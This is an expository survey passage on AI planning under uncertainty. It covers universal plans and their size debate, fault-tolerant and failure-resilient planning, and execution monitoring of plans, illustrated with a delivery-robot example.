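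They obtained both counts for 407 of the 505 problems. The validator ran out of time on 69 and the model counter on 29. In triangle tireworld, the worst domain, the validator couldn't finish listing the reachable states for 36 of the 40 problems. When the model counter succeeded, it took 13.9 seconds on average.

In 345 of the 407 problems, the policy covered more states than were reachable. The ratio of covered to reachable states in these problems ranged from 11 to 2.56 × 10¹¹⁸. Ratios this large come from irrelevant facts. Each irrelevant fact that a condition leaves open doubles the number of matching states, so 400 of them would multiply it by about 10¹²⁰. The largest ratios may be inflated because the formula, as Armstrong and Muise set it out, has no clause that limits a vehicle to one place at a time, so some of the combinations may describe impossible situations.

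In the other 62 problems, the count of covered states was lower than the number of reachable states because Armstrong and Muise left out some of each policy's entries. PRP labels each entry according to whether following the policy from there is guaranteed to reach the goal, and they counted only entries with that guarantee. All 62 policies had many entries without it, so the totals for these problems are underestimates. In the paper's example from triangle tireworld, the policy gives an action for a car at one location with sound tyres, but the entry has no guarantee and isn't counted.

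If a policy's conditions leave out irrelevant details, the machine doesn't have to stop and replan when those details change. If someone switches off the corridor lights while the delivery robot is at M, a policy that lists complete states may have no entry for "at M, lights off", but the entry "position = M" still applies. Leaving out the lights doesn't help if a porter has taken the robot to K, because the policy still needs an entry for that position.

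Regression treats a fact as irrelevant if no action in the model needs it, which is why it drops the lights. But if the robot actually steers by camera and can't see in the dark, the entry for M still sends it forward when the lights are off. A robot with a list of complete states would have found no entry and stopped. The compact policy prevents needless stops, but in this case it also removes the only sign that something was wrong.

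The guarantee depends just as much on the list of outcomes. In the original tireworld domain, an attempt to fit a spare tyre can fail, and only 3 of the 15 problems have strong plans. For their comparison of planners, Aminof and colleagues deleted that outcome from the model, and 12 of the 15 then had strong plans. In the zenotravel domain, removing the outcomes in which an action has no effect raised the number of problems with strong plans from none to all 15. Policies built on the edited models succeed in both the forward pass and the stricter backward pass, but their limit on the number of actions no longer holds if a real tyre change can fail.

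## How much recovery to prepare in advance

Four entries are enough to take the delivery robot to G from every state where that is possible, so its planner can prepare all of them. In a large model, preparing a response to every event may take more memory or computing time than is available. The planner can then prepare for only some events, and the machine has to stop and plan again when any other event happens. Researchers have argued since the 1980s about how much to prepare in advance.

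### The counting argument

Ginsberg objected to the size of universal plans, and his objection would hold even if computing them took no time. Suppose an agent has n sensors, each reporting one yes-or-no fact. If every combination of readings can occur, there are 2ⁿ situations, and a universal plan has to give an action for each. If the agent can only move or wait, three sensors allow 8 situations and therefore 2⁸ = 256 different plans. Twenty sensors allow 1,048,576 situations and 2 to the power of 1,048,576 plans.

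The agent has to store its plan, and Ginsberg considers storing it as a circuit of gates that each combine two signals into one. There are 16 types of gate, and each input can come from any sensor or any gate, so g gates can form at most 16ᵍ(g + n)²ᵍ⁺ᵃ circuits, where n is the number of sensors and a is the number of actions. With 20 sensors, one action and 1,000 gates, this is about 2²⁴⁰⁰⁰, far below the number of plans. The number of circuits reaches the number of plans only at about 31,000 gates, or about 20 million with 30 sensors. Most universal plans therefore need a circuit that grows exponentially with the number of sensors. Accepting roughly the right action doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes that the agent chooses only between acting and not acting.

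This result is about most plans, which follow no pattern in assigning actions to situations. A useful plan could be much simpler. Ginsberg accepted this but thought Schoppers had to show that real problems have such plans. As a test, he proposed stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks have more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements. Nilsson had written a universal plan for this task, but only by adding sensors that reported how much of the word was finished and which block to move first. Ginsberg remarked that success was hardly surprising with sensors like these.

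Ginsberg also doubted that real situations are simple. Schoppers had argued for universal plans using the example of a baby who wanders about and knocks over the robot's blocks. Ginsberg pointed out that a person whose first block keeps moving might carry both blocks at once, or shut the baby in the bathroom. The right choice could depend on where the baby is and even on whose baby it is.

### Caches, variables and markers

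Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, replied that a universal plan is a cache, a store of answers that saves a program from working them out again. The plan groups situations into classes and stores a reaction for each class, which takes more memory but shortens the average response time. He thought Ginsberg was defending one extreme of this trade-off and attacking the other, while he himself wanted more storage without going to either extreme.

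Five years later, Schoppers (1994) answered the counting argument itself in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, objecting that Ginsberg had treated the sensors as independent. If only w combinations of readings can occur, the average plan grows as w/log w. Variables reduce the size much further, because a single rule such as "if block x is on the block you need, put x on the table" covers every choice of x. A world of N blocks has roughly Nᴺ states, but Schoppers's universal plans for it grow only as N³. Going from 9 blocks to 18 multiplies the number of states by about 100 trillion, but multiplies N³ by only 8.

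More generally, he estimated that a plan with variables grows as (w/log w) raised to the power 1/logₚ(p + (b − 1)v), where p is the number of preconditions per action, v is how many of them introduce a new variable, and b is the number of objects each variable could stand for. Without variables, v is 0 and the power is 1, which gives the earlier estimate. With p = 3, v = 1 and b = 9, the power is about 0.46, so a million entries shrink to roughly 560, ignoring constant factors.

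Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, made a broader objection. The counting argument applies to any computation with many inputs, so by the same reasoning, vision would be impossible because an image has so many pixels. Vision is possible because images have structure. To demonstrate this, Chapman spent a day writing Blockhead, a program that solves a harder version of the fruitcake problem by copying whichever stack of blocks is furthest to the right. With 45 blocks, there are about 10⁵⁶ arrangements, and Blockhead acts correctly in all of them using a decision-making circuit of 152 gates.

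Blockhead's visual system tracks the scene with five markers rather than describing all of it. It can place a marker on a block with a given letter, move the marker a step at a time, or make it jump to the next object. One marker finds the bottom block of the stack to copy. Another finds a block with the same letter, and a third moves to the top of any blocks stacked on it. Blockhead moves the blocks on top to the table one by one, without identifying them. It then puts the matching block in place and moves the first marker up. Most of the 10⁵⁶ arrangements differ only in details that Blockhead does not check.

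The 152 gates don't include the visual system, which read the blocks' positions directly from the simulation. The markers also give Blockhead a memory, so it isn't a universal plan in Ginsberg's sense, where the same readings always produce the same action. But its operations are more general than Nilsson's special sensors. Blockhead shows that a controller can be small even when the number of states is huge. But Chapman found the structure himself, so the example doesn't show that a planner could find it.

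*Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (Ginsberg, 1989) distinguishes pure reactive plans, which specify an action for every situation, from caching reactive plans, which cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. Ginsberg thought both of his opponents accepted this distinction, and his original article had attacked only pure reactive plans. He did not object to preparing for all reasonably likely events, or even vaguely likely ones, provided that the agent could replan when something else happened. However, he doubted that caching was worth much research. Schoppers had found that a decision tree cut the time needed to look up a stored plan by about 30 percent, but Ginsberg expected situations with no stored plan to take up most of the time.

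### What complexity theory settles

The debate relied on examples and averages. Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000), in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, instead proved a theorem about problems in which every action has a single outcome. They call a universal plan acceptance-complete if following it from any state where a solution exists reaches the goal in finitely many steps. This is the weakest of their standards, since the plan may do anything in states that have no solution. It is still broader than completeness for a policy with one start state, because it applies to every solvable state the model can describe.

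Jonsson and colleagues proved that no method can give every planning problem an acceptance-complete universal plan that is both small and quick to consult, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. "Small" and "quick" mean that memory and time per decision grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The polynomial hierarchy is a sequence of classes of increasingly hard computational problems, and it collapses if all the classes above some level are the same. Most theorists believe that it does not collapse, but nobody has proved it.

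The proof encodes the satisfiability problem 3SAT, a well-known hard problem, as a planning problem. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x is true or y is false or z is true", and the task is to find values for the variables that satisfy every clause. With n variables, there are at most 8n³ different clauses. For each n, Jonsson and colleagues build one planning model whose actions give each variable a value and tick off the clauses that value satisfies. The goal is to tick every clause. The initial state determines the formula, because clauses that aren't in the formula start out ticked.

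A single universal plan for this model would therefore solve every satisfiable formula with n variables in at most 8n³ + 2n actions, or 8,020 for ten variables. If the plan were always small and quick to consult, it would be a compact aid that made all these formulas of a given size easy to solve. Karp and Lipton had already shown that such aids would collapse the hierarchy. The theorem holds even if actions never make a fact false and have at most two preconditions each. Using Schoppers's variables doesn't avoid the result, because the theorem applies however the plan is written down.

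Dropping either the memory limit or the time limit makes the task trivial. With unlimited memory, the agent can store the right action for every state in a decision tree and find it quickly. With unlimited time, it needs almost no storage, because it can run a planner in each state and carry out the first action of the plan. The planner must then always find a shortest plan, or the agent may never reach the goal. Jonsson and colleagues give an example with a fact q that has nothing to do with the goal. If the planner returns "make q false, then achieve the goal" when q is true, and "make q true, then achieve the goal" when q is false, an agent that replans after every action will switch q between true and false forever.

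So no encoding removes Schoppers's trade-off between time and space in the worst case. The theorem still allows small, fast plans in particular domains, such as the blocks world. It also doesn't apply to policies that cover only the states reachable from one initial state, as PR2's compact policies do.

Jonsson and colleagues found another exception by letting the agent choose actions at random. If every action can be undone by another, an agent that wanders randomly will eventually reach every reachable state. The program is tiny and each decision is quick, but the agent may have to make a great many decisions. With ten yes-or-no facts, under their general bound, the agent must take more than five billion steps before it can conclude with 90 percent confidence that the goal is unreachable. The method also can't handle the delivery robot's pit, because the robot can't undo a fall.

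### Tolerating a fixed number of faults

A planner can limit its work by preparing for only a certain number of faults, where a fault is any secondary effect of an action. An n-fault-tolerant plan is certain to reach the goal if at most n faults occur during the run. Jensen and colleagues compare this to a twin-engined aircraft, which can survive the failure of one engine but perhaps not both.

The formal definition of an n-fault-tolerant plan adds a fault counter f to the state, so that a state becomes a pair (s, f). An action's primary effect leaves f unchanged. A secondary effect adds one to f and can occur only while f is less than n. An n-fault-tolerant plan is a strong plan for this enlarged model, so the backward search for strong plans can find it. The number of states grows by a factor of n + 1.

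For the delivery robot, slipping into L and falling into P are both faults. The plan with the shortest worst case changes as the limit rises.

| Fault limit | Entry for L | Longest run within the limit | Chance of not delivering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 2 actions | 0.1 |
| 1 | shortcut | 2 actions | 0.01 |
| 2 or more | detour | 3 actions | 0 |

With a limit of one fault, the planner picks the shortcut. The slip into L has already used up that fault, so the shortcut is perfectly safe in the model. A limit on faults is an assumption about the world, and a planner that minimises the number of actions will choose a shorter plan even if it is safe only under that assumption.

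The limit also makes some otherwise unsolvable problems solvable. If every action has K as a secondary effect, to allow for the porter, no strong plan exists. With one fault allowed, the robot can drive from K to M and then go to G, and no run takes more than four actions. "Return" also becomes a guaranteed recovery without assuming fairness. After n slips, the robot has taken at most 2n + 2 actions.

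The machine doesn't necessarily have to count its faults. Domshlak (2013) proved in *Fault Tolerant Planning: Complexity and Compilation* that if every action has a primary effect and an n-fault-tolerant plan exists, then there is also one whose actions depend only on the current state. If a plan uses different actions in the same state after one fault and after two, the planner can use the one-fault action in both cases, because the plan that follows it tolerates more further faults than the two-fault case requires.

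### Growing two plans together

For a limit of one fault, Jensen and colleagues developed an algorithm called 1-FTP. It builds a main plan, for use before any fault, and a recovery plan, for use afterwards. Both start with only the goal covered and grow backwards:

1. Find uncovered states with an action whose primary effect leads into the main plan.
2. Keep only the actions whose faults all land in states that the recovery plan covers, and add them to the main plan.
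3. If there are none to keep, extend the recovery plan by one step, assuming no more faults, and try again. If it can't grow, no plan exists.
4. Stop when the main plan covers the start.

On the delivery robot's original model, 1-FTP first adds "M: go" to the main plan, then "L: detour" and "K: drive to M". It can't yet add "S: go", because a slip leads to L and the recovery plan is still empty. So it extends the recovery plan by one step, which adds "M: go" and "L: shortcut". The recovery plan now covers the slip, so 1-FTP adds "S: go" to the main plan. A robot that slips into L follows the recovery plan and takes the shortcut, not the main plan's detour.

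1-FTP extends the recovery plan only when the main plan is stuck. This saves work but can produce a longer worst case than necessary. In an example from the paper, a machine can reach the goal by either of two routes, each three actions long. On the left route, only the last action can fail, and a failure leaves the machine one action from the goal, so the worst case is four actions. On the right route, only the first action can fail, and a failure leaves the machine two actions from the goal, so the worst case is three.

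1-FTP chooses the left route. To accept the right one, it would need a recovery plan two steps deep, but after the first recovery step it can always extend the main plan along the left route, so it never takes the second step. The slower method, which searches the enlarged model with the fault counter, finds the plan with a worst case of three.

The separate recovery plan is most useful when a fault takes the machine far from where it was heading. In a model of a steel plant in Ghent, for example, a fault can put a treatment machine permanently out of action. Jensen and colleagues tried four algorithms on this model, and only a version of 1-FTP with heuristic guidance performed well. In several other domains, plain 1-FTP was about twice as fast as the search with the fault counter. Tolerating even one fault can require more redundancy than a system has. Jensen and colleagues could include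 only two of the four original faults in a model of NASA's Deep Space One spacecraft, because its electrical system couldn't recover from the others.

### How a fault limit changes the difficulty

Recovery can require preparation long before anything goes wrong. In Domshlak's example, a robot may get a flat tyre on any later stretch of its journey, and two places near the start each hold one spare. If the robot plans for no faults, it drives straight to the destination. If it plans for one fault, it stops on the way to pick up a spare. If it plans for two, it first goes to the other place for a spare, then comes back and collects the second before setting out. A robot that waits for a flat tyre before planning its recovery may have no spare within reach.

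Domshlak proved that fault-tolerant planning is easier than strong planning when each action has only one primary effect. Deciding whether an n-fault-tolerant plan exists is then in PSPACE, which also contains classical planning. A program can follow the normal course of the plan one step at a time. At each possible fault, it calls itself to check for a recovery with one fewer fault allowed. At most n of these calls are open at once, and each needs to store only one state and a step count. If actions can have two or more primary effects, the problem is as hard as strong planning.

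The problem's complexity drops to NP if the fault limit is a fixed number and the length of every run is bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. Such a plan has few enough branches that a program can write it out in full and check it. This is consistent with the theorem of Jonsson and colleagues, because a fault-tolerant plan has to cover only the states reachable from one start with a few faults, not every solvable state.

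Domshlak also showed how to translate these problems into classical planning. The translated plan is a single long sequence that deals with the branches one after another, using a separate copy of the facts for each fault count to keep track of unfinished branches. He tested the translation on 30 grid problems with flat tyres, allowing ten minutes per problem. With at most one fault, the classical planner Fast Downward found a plan or proved that none existed for all 30 problems, each within 28 seconds. Contingent-FF, a planner that handled the branches directly, settled only eight.

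### Actions that fail and stay failed

Fault-tolerant planning needs a list of what each failure does. *Action-Failure Resilient Planning*, by Aineto, Gaudenzi and colleagues, replaces this list with the assumption that a failed action leaves the state unchanged and that the agent can't use that action again. This suits failures such as a closed road or an empty petrol station, where trying again is pointless.

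A state is 0-resilient if some plan leads from it to the goal. A goal state is k-resilient for every k. Any other state s is k-resilient if it has an action a that leads to a k-resilient state when it succeeds, and s is still (k − 1)-resilient using only the other actions when a fails. A K-resilient plan passes only through K-resilient states.

The delivery robot has no 1-resilient plan. "Go" is the only action at S and at M, so a locked door at either place ends the journey. L is 1-resilient, because the robot can take the detour if someone has blocked the shortcut. It isn't 2-resilient, because the detour leads to M, where a second failure would leave the robot stuck. The robot's strong plan handles every modelled slip, but no policy on this map would handle a permanent obstruction at M. The building would need another door to fix that.

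RESPLAN, an algorithm by Aineto and colleagues, uses a classical planner to find a plan and then tests the states along it, starting near the goal. For each state, it removes the planned action and checks whether the goal can still be reached with one fewer failure allowed. If a state fails the test, RESPLAN records this and uses the classical planner to find a route that avoids that state. In the paper's example, a traveller's first route passes through F, where a train is the only way to continue. RESPLAN rejects F and finds a route through D, which has a road, a railway and a detour through F.

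Aineto and colleagues tested RESPLAN on 136 problems, with a limit of 30 minutes and 32 GB of memory for each. They compared it with MyND and FOND-SAT, which had to solve translated versions of the problems that included a failure counter.

| Failures allowed | Solved by RESPLAN | Solved by MyND | Solved by FOND-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 19 | 13 |
| 2 | 41 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

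The researchers designed 30 of these problems to have plenty of redundancy. On the other 106, which came from planning competitions, RESPLAN found 56 plans that tolerate one failure, 12 that tolerate two, and none that tolerate three or four. Many of these problems have no resilient plan. MyND was better than RESPLAN at proving this at higher failure limits. With four failures allowed, MyND proved 15 problems unsolvable and RESPLAN proved 9. RESPLAN works backwards from the end of a candidate plan, so it may spend most of its time on the last part before discovering that the plan is useless.

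After more than K failures, the agent can still replan, but it no longer has a guarantee.

### Stopping at a chosen risk

A limit on the number of faults treats rare and common faults alike. If the model includes probabilities, the planner can instead keep preparing recoveries until the machine is unlikely to need more. *RFF*, by Teichteil-Königsbuch, Infantes and Kuter, describes a planner that works this way. Like PR2, it uses a classical planner, in this case FF, to find one path to the goal. It then uses FF to find paths from states that other outcomes could lead to and that the plan does not yet cover. The model it gives FF includes only the most probable outcome of each action. RFF stops when the estimated probability of reaching an uncovered state is no higher than a threshold set by the user.

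RFF estimates this chance by simulating many runs of the policy and counting how many end in an uncovered state. For the delivery robot, the first path covers S and M, and the chance of leaving the policy is 0.1. If the threshold is 0.2, RFF stops there. If it is 0.05, RFF adds a path from L, the shortcut, whose most probable outcome is G. The only uncovered state left is P, which the robot reaches with probability 0.01, so RFF stops.

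If the threshold is 0.005, RFF has to plan from P, where no plan exists. Teichteil-Königsbuch and colleagues say that their algorithm doesn't yet handle dead ends. Dead ends matter because the threshold applies to the chance of having to replan, not the chance of failing. RFF counts both stopping in L and falling into the pit as leaving the policy, although the robot can plan its way out only from L. The simulation may also miss a rare disaster. In 100 simulated runs, the robot has a 37 percent chance of never falling into the pit.

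The target of the new paths also matters. RFF can aim for the original goal or, to avoid computing the same stretch of path twice, for states that the policy already covers. If it aims for S or M, its path from L will be the return or the detour, and it will avoid the pit, but only because those states happen to be close.

RFF won the track for fully observable probabilistic problems at the International Planning Competition (2008). FF-Replan, which prepares a single plan and calls the planner again whenever the machine departs from that plan, had won in 2004. PROST, by Keller and Eyerich, won a similar track in 2011 (ICAPS, 2011). These results are too old to show how RFF would compare with current planners.

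### Choosing how much to prepare

Marks, Hammond and Converse argue that the right mix of advance planning and reaction depends on features of the application. The methods above suggest which features matter most.

How much recovery to prepare depends partly on how long the machine can safely wait. If the delivery robot can stand in L while a planner runs for five seconds, a missing entry adds an average of half a second per trip, because the robot slips only one time in ten. If lorries use the lane, five seconds may be too long, and the robot needs a stored response even though it will seldom use it. Chapman doubted in 1989 that combining a planner with a reactive system would work, because planning was so slow. Planners have since improved a great deal. RESPLAN, for instance, solved 63 of its 85 one-failure problems in under ten seconds each, but that is still too slow for a machine that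 must react at once.

A fault limit is more useful when faults are rare. Suppose a job takes 20 actions and each fails independently with probability 0.01. The chance of more than one fault is about 1.7 percent, and the chance of more than two is about 0.1 percent, so a limit of one or two faults covers nearly every run. If each action fails with probability 0.1, more than two faults occur in about 32 percent of runs. A strong cyclic policy, which has no fault limit, is then a better choice if fairness holds. Faults with a common cause, such as a failing battery, tend to occur together, so assuming independence makes a low limit look safer than it is.

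Memory limits how much recovery can be prepared in advance. A plan of 20 actions, each with one way to fail, has 20 places where the first fault could happen. If each recovery also takes about 20 actions, there are around 400 combinations of two faults and 8,000 of three. Many of these combinations lead to the same states, and a policy entry that lists only the relevant conditions can cover many states, so the stored policy may be much smaller. If the policy still doesn't fit, the planner can leave out the recoveries that are easiest to compute later.

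Dead ends matter more than any of this, because a machine has to prepare for them in advance. Replanning works only if the goal is still reachable when the planner starts. The robot with the flat tyre needed to collect its spares before it set out, and saving memory or planning time would not have made up for leaving them behind. A planner with little time should therefore first check the actions whose faults the machine can't undo, however rare those faults are.

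For the delivery robot, this means storing the detour at L, which takes one entry and keeps the robot out of the pit. The entry for K can wait, because a robot in the loading bay can stand still while it works out how to leave.

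## Noticing an unforeseen state and judging whether it matters

A robot in the loading bay must notice that it is there before it can work out how to leave. Execution monitoring means comparing what a machine observes with what its plan relies on, and deciding whether to carry on. The simplest monitor compares the observed state with the complete state the planner predicted. Any difference counts as a problem, so the delivery robot would stop whenever someone switched off a light. A better monitor checks only the facts that the remaining steps depend on.

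### What the remaining steps need

Regression, the backward step that PR2 uses to build its policies, also gives the conditions that a monitor checks. *Monitoring the Execution of Partial-Order Plans via Regression* (Muise, McIlraith and Beck, 2011) gives the facts that must hold before an action with a single outcome as (ψ \ ADD) ∪ PRE, where ψ is the set of facts needed afterwards, ADD is the set of facts the action makes true, and PRE is the set of its preconditions.

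Suppose the delivery robot has a weight sensor, and its model records whether the parcel is on board and whether the lights are on. The goal is now "at G, parcel on board". Regressing it through the plan "go, go" gives these conditions:

| Remaining plan | Facts needed |
|---|---|
| go, go | at S, parcel on board |
| go | at M, parcel on board |
| nothing | at G, parcel on board |

If the lights go out while the robot is at M, the condition for the last "go" still holds and the robot continues. If the parcel has fallen off, the condition fails and the plan no longer works, even though "go" is still applicable at M. A monitor that checked only the preconditions of the next action would send the robot to G with nothing to deliver.

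Monitors of this type date back to 1972 and PLANEX, the program that carried out plans for the robot Shakey. *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution* (Fritz and McIlraith, 2007) formalised the method. The basic algorithm checks the conditions from the end of the plan backwards and carries out the first step it finds whose condition holds. If a porter carries the robot and its parcel from S to M, the robot continues from M, but if he takes it to K, no condition holds and the robot has to replan. Fritz and McIlraith prove that, given a correct model and state estimate, the algorithm continues exactly when some remaining part of the plan still leads to the goal.

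A partial-order plan, which fixes the order of actions only where necessary, can remain usable after more changes than a fixed list. Suppose a robot has to hand over three parcels in any order, and someone takes the second one to its recipient by hand. The robot cannot resume the fixed list "first, second, third" at any step, because starting at the first or second step requires the second parcel to be on its shelf, and starting at the third leaves the first parcel undelivered. With a partial-order plan, it can still hand over the first and third parcels. Muise and colleagues compile the conditions for every permitted order into one decision diagram, which returns the first action of the shortest remaining plan that works. In five competition domains, this covered up to 2.5 times as many states as monitoring a fixed list. Even for a fixed list, looking up the action in a diagram was 2 to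 17 times faster than checking the conditions one by one. However, k actions in any order produce 2ᵏ − 1 conditions, so the diagram can become too large, and the method became unwieldy above about 15 actions.

### Still working or still the best

A plan can still work after a change but no longer be the cheapest. *Monitoring Policy Execution* (Fritz and McIlraith, 2007) gives the example of a buyer who can drive to either of two markets. The drive costs 381 to market 1 and 458 to market 2, and each drive has a 20 percent chance of a traffic jam that adds a fifth to its cost. The goods cost 17 at market 1 and 14 at market 2. The expected totals are about 413 and 490, so the buyer sets out for market 1.

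A price change at a third market the planner never considered can't affect this choice. If the risk of a jam on the way to market 1 rises to 50 percent, the expected total there rises to 436, which is still lower than at market 2. If the buyer needs more goods, the lower price at market 2 matters more, but the order would have to grow about 27-fold before market 2 became the better choice. The original plan works in all these cases, so a monitor that checks only whether the plan works would never recommend switching.

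To check whether a plan is still the best, the monitor also needs the alternatives that the planner rejected. Fritz and McIlraith save these alternatives during the original search and regress the formula for each one's estimated cost to the current step. When a fact changes, the monitor recalculates only the formulas that contain it. Fritz and McIlraith tested the version for plans without chance outcomes on 2,574 shopping problems, changing a price, a cost or some other fact in each. The monitor was on average 209 times faster than replanning, and slower in only eight cases.

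| Monitor's finding | Cases | Was a new plan needed? |
|---|---|---|
| plan still the best | 1,785 | no |
| plan no longer works | 105 | yes |
| plan possibly not the best | 684 | yes in 344, no in 340 |

The 340 false alarms occur because the rejected alternatives are unfinished plans. An alternative may look better after a change only because the planner underestimates its remaining cost. Checking this would take more planning, so the monitor triggers replanning as a precaution. Replanning after every change would have been unnecessary in 2,125 cases, and the monitor avoided most of this. These proportions depend on the changes the researchers chose to make, so they are weak evidence of how often a real change matters.

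Muise and colleagues' monitor checks only whether the planned actions can still reach the goal in some order. It selects the order with the fewest actions left, but doesn't search for a more efficient plan that uses other actions. This is enough when reaching the goal matters more than efficiency, and it avoids storing alternative plans.

### Tests for states the controller did not plan for

Checks take time and may need sensors that the machine is using for something else. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* treats what to check, and when, as a decision problem. The inputs are the chance that a precondition fails, the cost of acting when it has failed, the value of the best alternative plan, and a model of the monitoring process. For example, if the delivery robot loses its parcel on one trip in a hundred, and a check at M would then save it a wasted last leg that costs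 2, the check saves an average of 0.02 per trip. The check should cost less than that, unless finding the parcel early has some further value.

The problem is harder for a controller that must respond by fixed deadlines. In *Detecting and Reacting to Unplanned-for World States*, Atkins, Durfee and Shin (1997) worked on CIRCA, which combines a planner with a separate real-time controller. The controller repeatedly runs a schedule of tests, each paired with an action. It detects only what it has a test for, so the planner must also schedule tests for unplanned states. Atkins and colleagues build tests for three classes of state.

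| Class | Meaning | How the planner lists the states |
|---|---|---|
| deadend | the plan keeps the system safe but never leads to the goal | follow the plan from each reachable state and look for a goal |
| removed | the planner dropped the state as unlikely because the schedule was too full | put the unlikely events back and see which new states appear |
| imminent failure | the planner thought the state unreachable, and one modelled event leads from it to failure | list every state in which such an event could happen, and leave out the reachable ones |

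"Deadend" is broader here than a dead end as defined earlier, because it includes states where a way to the goal exists but the planner didn't choose it. For each class, CIRCA gives ID3, a program that learns decision trees, the listed states as examples to detect and reachable states as examples to ignore. ID3 returns a short test that separates the two groups, so the controller doesn't have to compare the current state with a long list. The list of imminent-failure states can be exponentially long, so Atkins and colleagues suggest sampling it, though this loses some accuracy.

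CIRCA has no test for a modelled state that the planner considered both unreachable and harmless. The delivery robot's loading bay is one such state. From there, a CIRCA controller might return to a planned state by luck, enter an imminent-failure state and detect it, or stay safe forever without reaching its goal.

Atkins and colleagues tested CIRCA in a flight simulator by having the landing gear unexpectedly retract on the final approach. In two runs without detection, the aircraft crashed, once by landing with its gear up and once by flying straight on until it ran out of fuel. In two other runs, CIRCA detected the problem but had no action for lowering the gear. The aircraft circled and landed safely only in the run where the gear happened to lock into place. In the last three runs, CIRCA could lower the gear, and its model classified the fault as a deadend, a removed state or an imminent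 failure. Each time, the aircraft went around again, lowered its gear and landed. These seven runs, with one main fault, show that the detection tests can work but don't establish how often they fail. The researchers also assumed that the aircraft was high enough for the planner to finish before a crash.

### Expectations for policies

A policy that lists complete states for five blocks has no entry for a state with a sixth block, even if the extra block is out of the way. In *Policy Regression for Monitoring Execution in Goal Reasoning Systems*, Reifsnyder and Munoz-Avila attach expectations, or conditions to check against the agent's observations, to each state in the policy. If the observed state isn't in the policy but meets the expectations of a state that the last action could have produced, the agent takes the action listed for that state. The extra block therefore matters only if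 it affects a fact that the policy needs.

An action can have several outcomes, and a fact may matter after only one of them. Reifsnyder and Munoz-Avila unroll the policy into a tree, following each looping branch only once on any path. They then regress the goal through the tree to find the values each branch needs, and weight each value by the probability of that branch. To judge an observed value, the monitor starts from 1, subtracts the weights of any different values that the policy needs, and then subtracts the probability that the policy would have failed anyway. In their experiments, they counted a result below 0.5 as a discrepancy.

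Suppose again that the delivery robot's detour works only with the lights on. At S, the robot will need the lights only if it slips, so "lights on" has a weight of 0.1. If the lights are off, the result is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and the robot sets out. PR2 would require the lights to be on at S, because it is designed to guarantee success under every outcome. Which is better depends on how bad it would be for the robot to get stuck in a dark side lane. The weighted method also checks each fact separately. If two branches, each with probability 0.4, need two different facts and both are missing, each fact passes with a score of 0.6, although the policy now has only a 0.2 chance of success.

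Reifsnyder and Munoz-Avila compared four types of expectation in two simulated domains. In the first, the agent builds a tower of ten blocks while an arsonist sets blocks on fire, and stacking a block fails one time in ten. Agents that checked only the next action and its effects failed in nearly every run because they didn't notice when an earlier block had fallen off. Agents that used regression without starting from the goal did no better. Agents that remembered the effects of all their past actions noticed fallen blocks but let blocks burn until they needed them, and so had the highest costs. Regression from the goal identified in advance which blocks the tower would need. Agents that used it put out fires early and failed in 17 percent of runs, which matches the failure rate built into the policy.

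In the second domain, an agent lights three beacons on a grid where patches turn to mud and beacons can go out. Regression from the goal again avoided most of the failures, at a slightly higher cost than the two methods that ignored extinguished beacons. The experiments measured costs and failures, not how often an agent correctly ignored a harmless change, so only the method's definition supports the example of the extra block.

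### False alarms and missed deviations

Even a monitor based on regression can raise false alarms if its conditions are stricter than necessary. *Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms* (Little and Muise, 2026) studies models with axioms, which are rules that derive some facts from others. Suppose a rule makes the route clear if either the east door or the west door is open. The exact condition for driving on contains an "or", but the paper's method stores only lists of values, which are quick to check, so it keeps one set of values that makes the route clear in the original plan, such as "east door open". If the east door then closes while the west door is open, the condition fails although the robot could carry on. The stored condition can only err by being too strict, because any state that meets it is good enough. The method still cut the number of variables to monitor by up to 70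 percent, and in several domains the monitor recovered from unexpected changes more than half the time.

An agent misses deviations when it checks too little. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) describes an agent that compares the expected effects of its latest action with what happened. Its designers choose which effects matter most and write these expectations into the action definitions, so they don't have to modify the planner. The agent won't notice a change in an effect that they left out. An agent that checks only its latest action would also miss a parcel that fell off two steps ago, unless the loss affected the latest action.

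Wrong state estimates can produce either error. Azran, Navat and Keren (2026), in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, use a vision-language model, a neural network that answers questions about images, to determine which facts a robot treats as true. In one example, a radio stands behind the robot's gripper, and the network's answer is that the robot is holding a book. The robot drives to the shelf before discovering the mistake and replanning. In another, the robot needs a bowl hidden in a cabinet, but it keeps planning to drive to the bowl and never finishes the task.

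The system stores a probability for each fact instead of marking it true or false. It plans for the smallest set of likely states whose total probability reaches a chosen threshold. It replans if the next action would be unsafe in one of those states or if the rest of the plan has become unlikely to succeed, so a single odd reading needn't trigger a new plan. In simulated household tasks, it succeeded more often than systems that treat the network's answers as certain.

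The probabilities can still be misleading because the system combines readings by multiplying their odds. Starting from 0.5, three readings of 0.8 in favour of "holding the book" give odds of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or a probability of about 98 percent. This is reasonable if the errors in the readings are independent. But if the radio is behind the gripper in all three images, the readings share the same error, and the system gives a false state a probability close to 1.

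Separating the robot's current observations from its remembered ones also helps. The system in *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (2026) records where and when it last saw each object that has left its view, so the planner can account for the possibility that someone has since moved it.

### Unmodelled states that look familiar

None of these checks would reveal the jammed wheel at M, because the delivery robot's model has no variable for it. Atkins and colleagues excluded such states from their work, since a planner can't list states it can't describe. The only remaining evidence is a failed prediction, as when the robot executes "go" but stays at M.

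*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) uses repeated prediction failures to detect change. Its agent learns rules that predict the effects of actions, then stops learning. It resumes learning if a rule fails several times in a row, or if several consecutive visits to the same state produce only failed predictions. The designer chooses how many failures to require.

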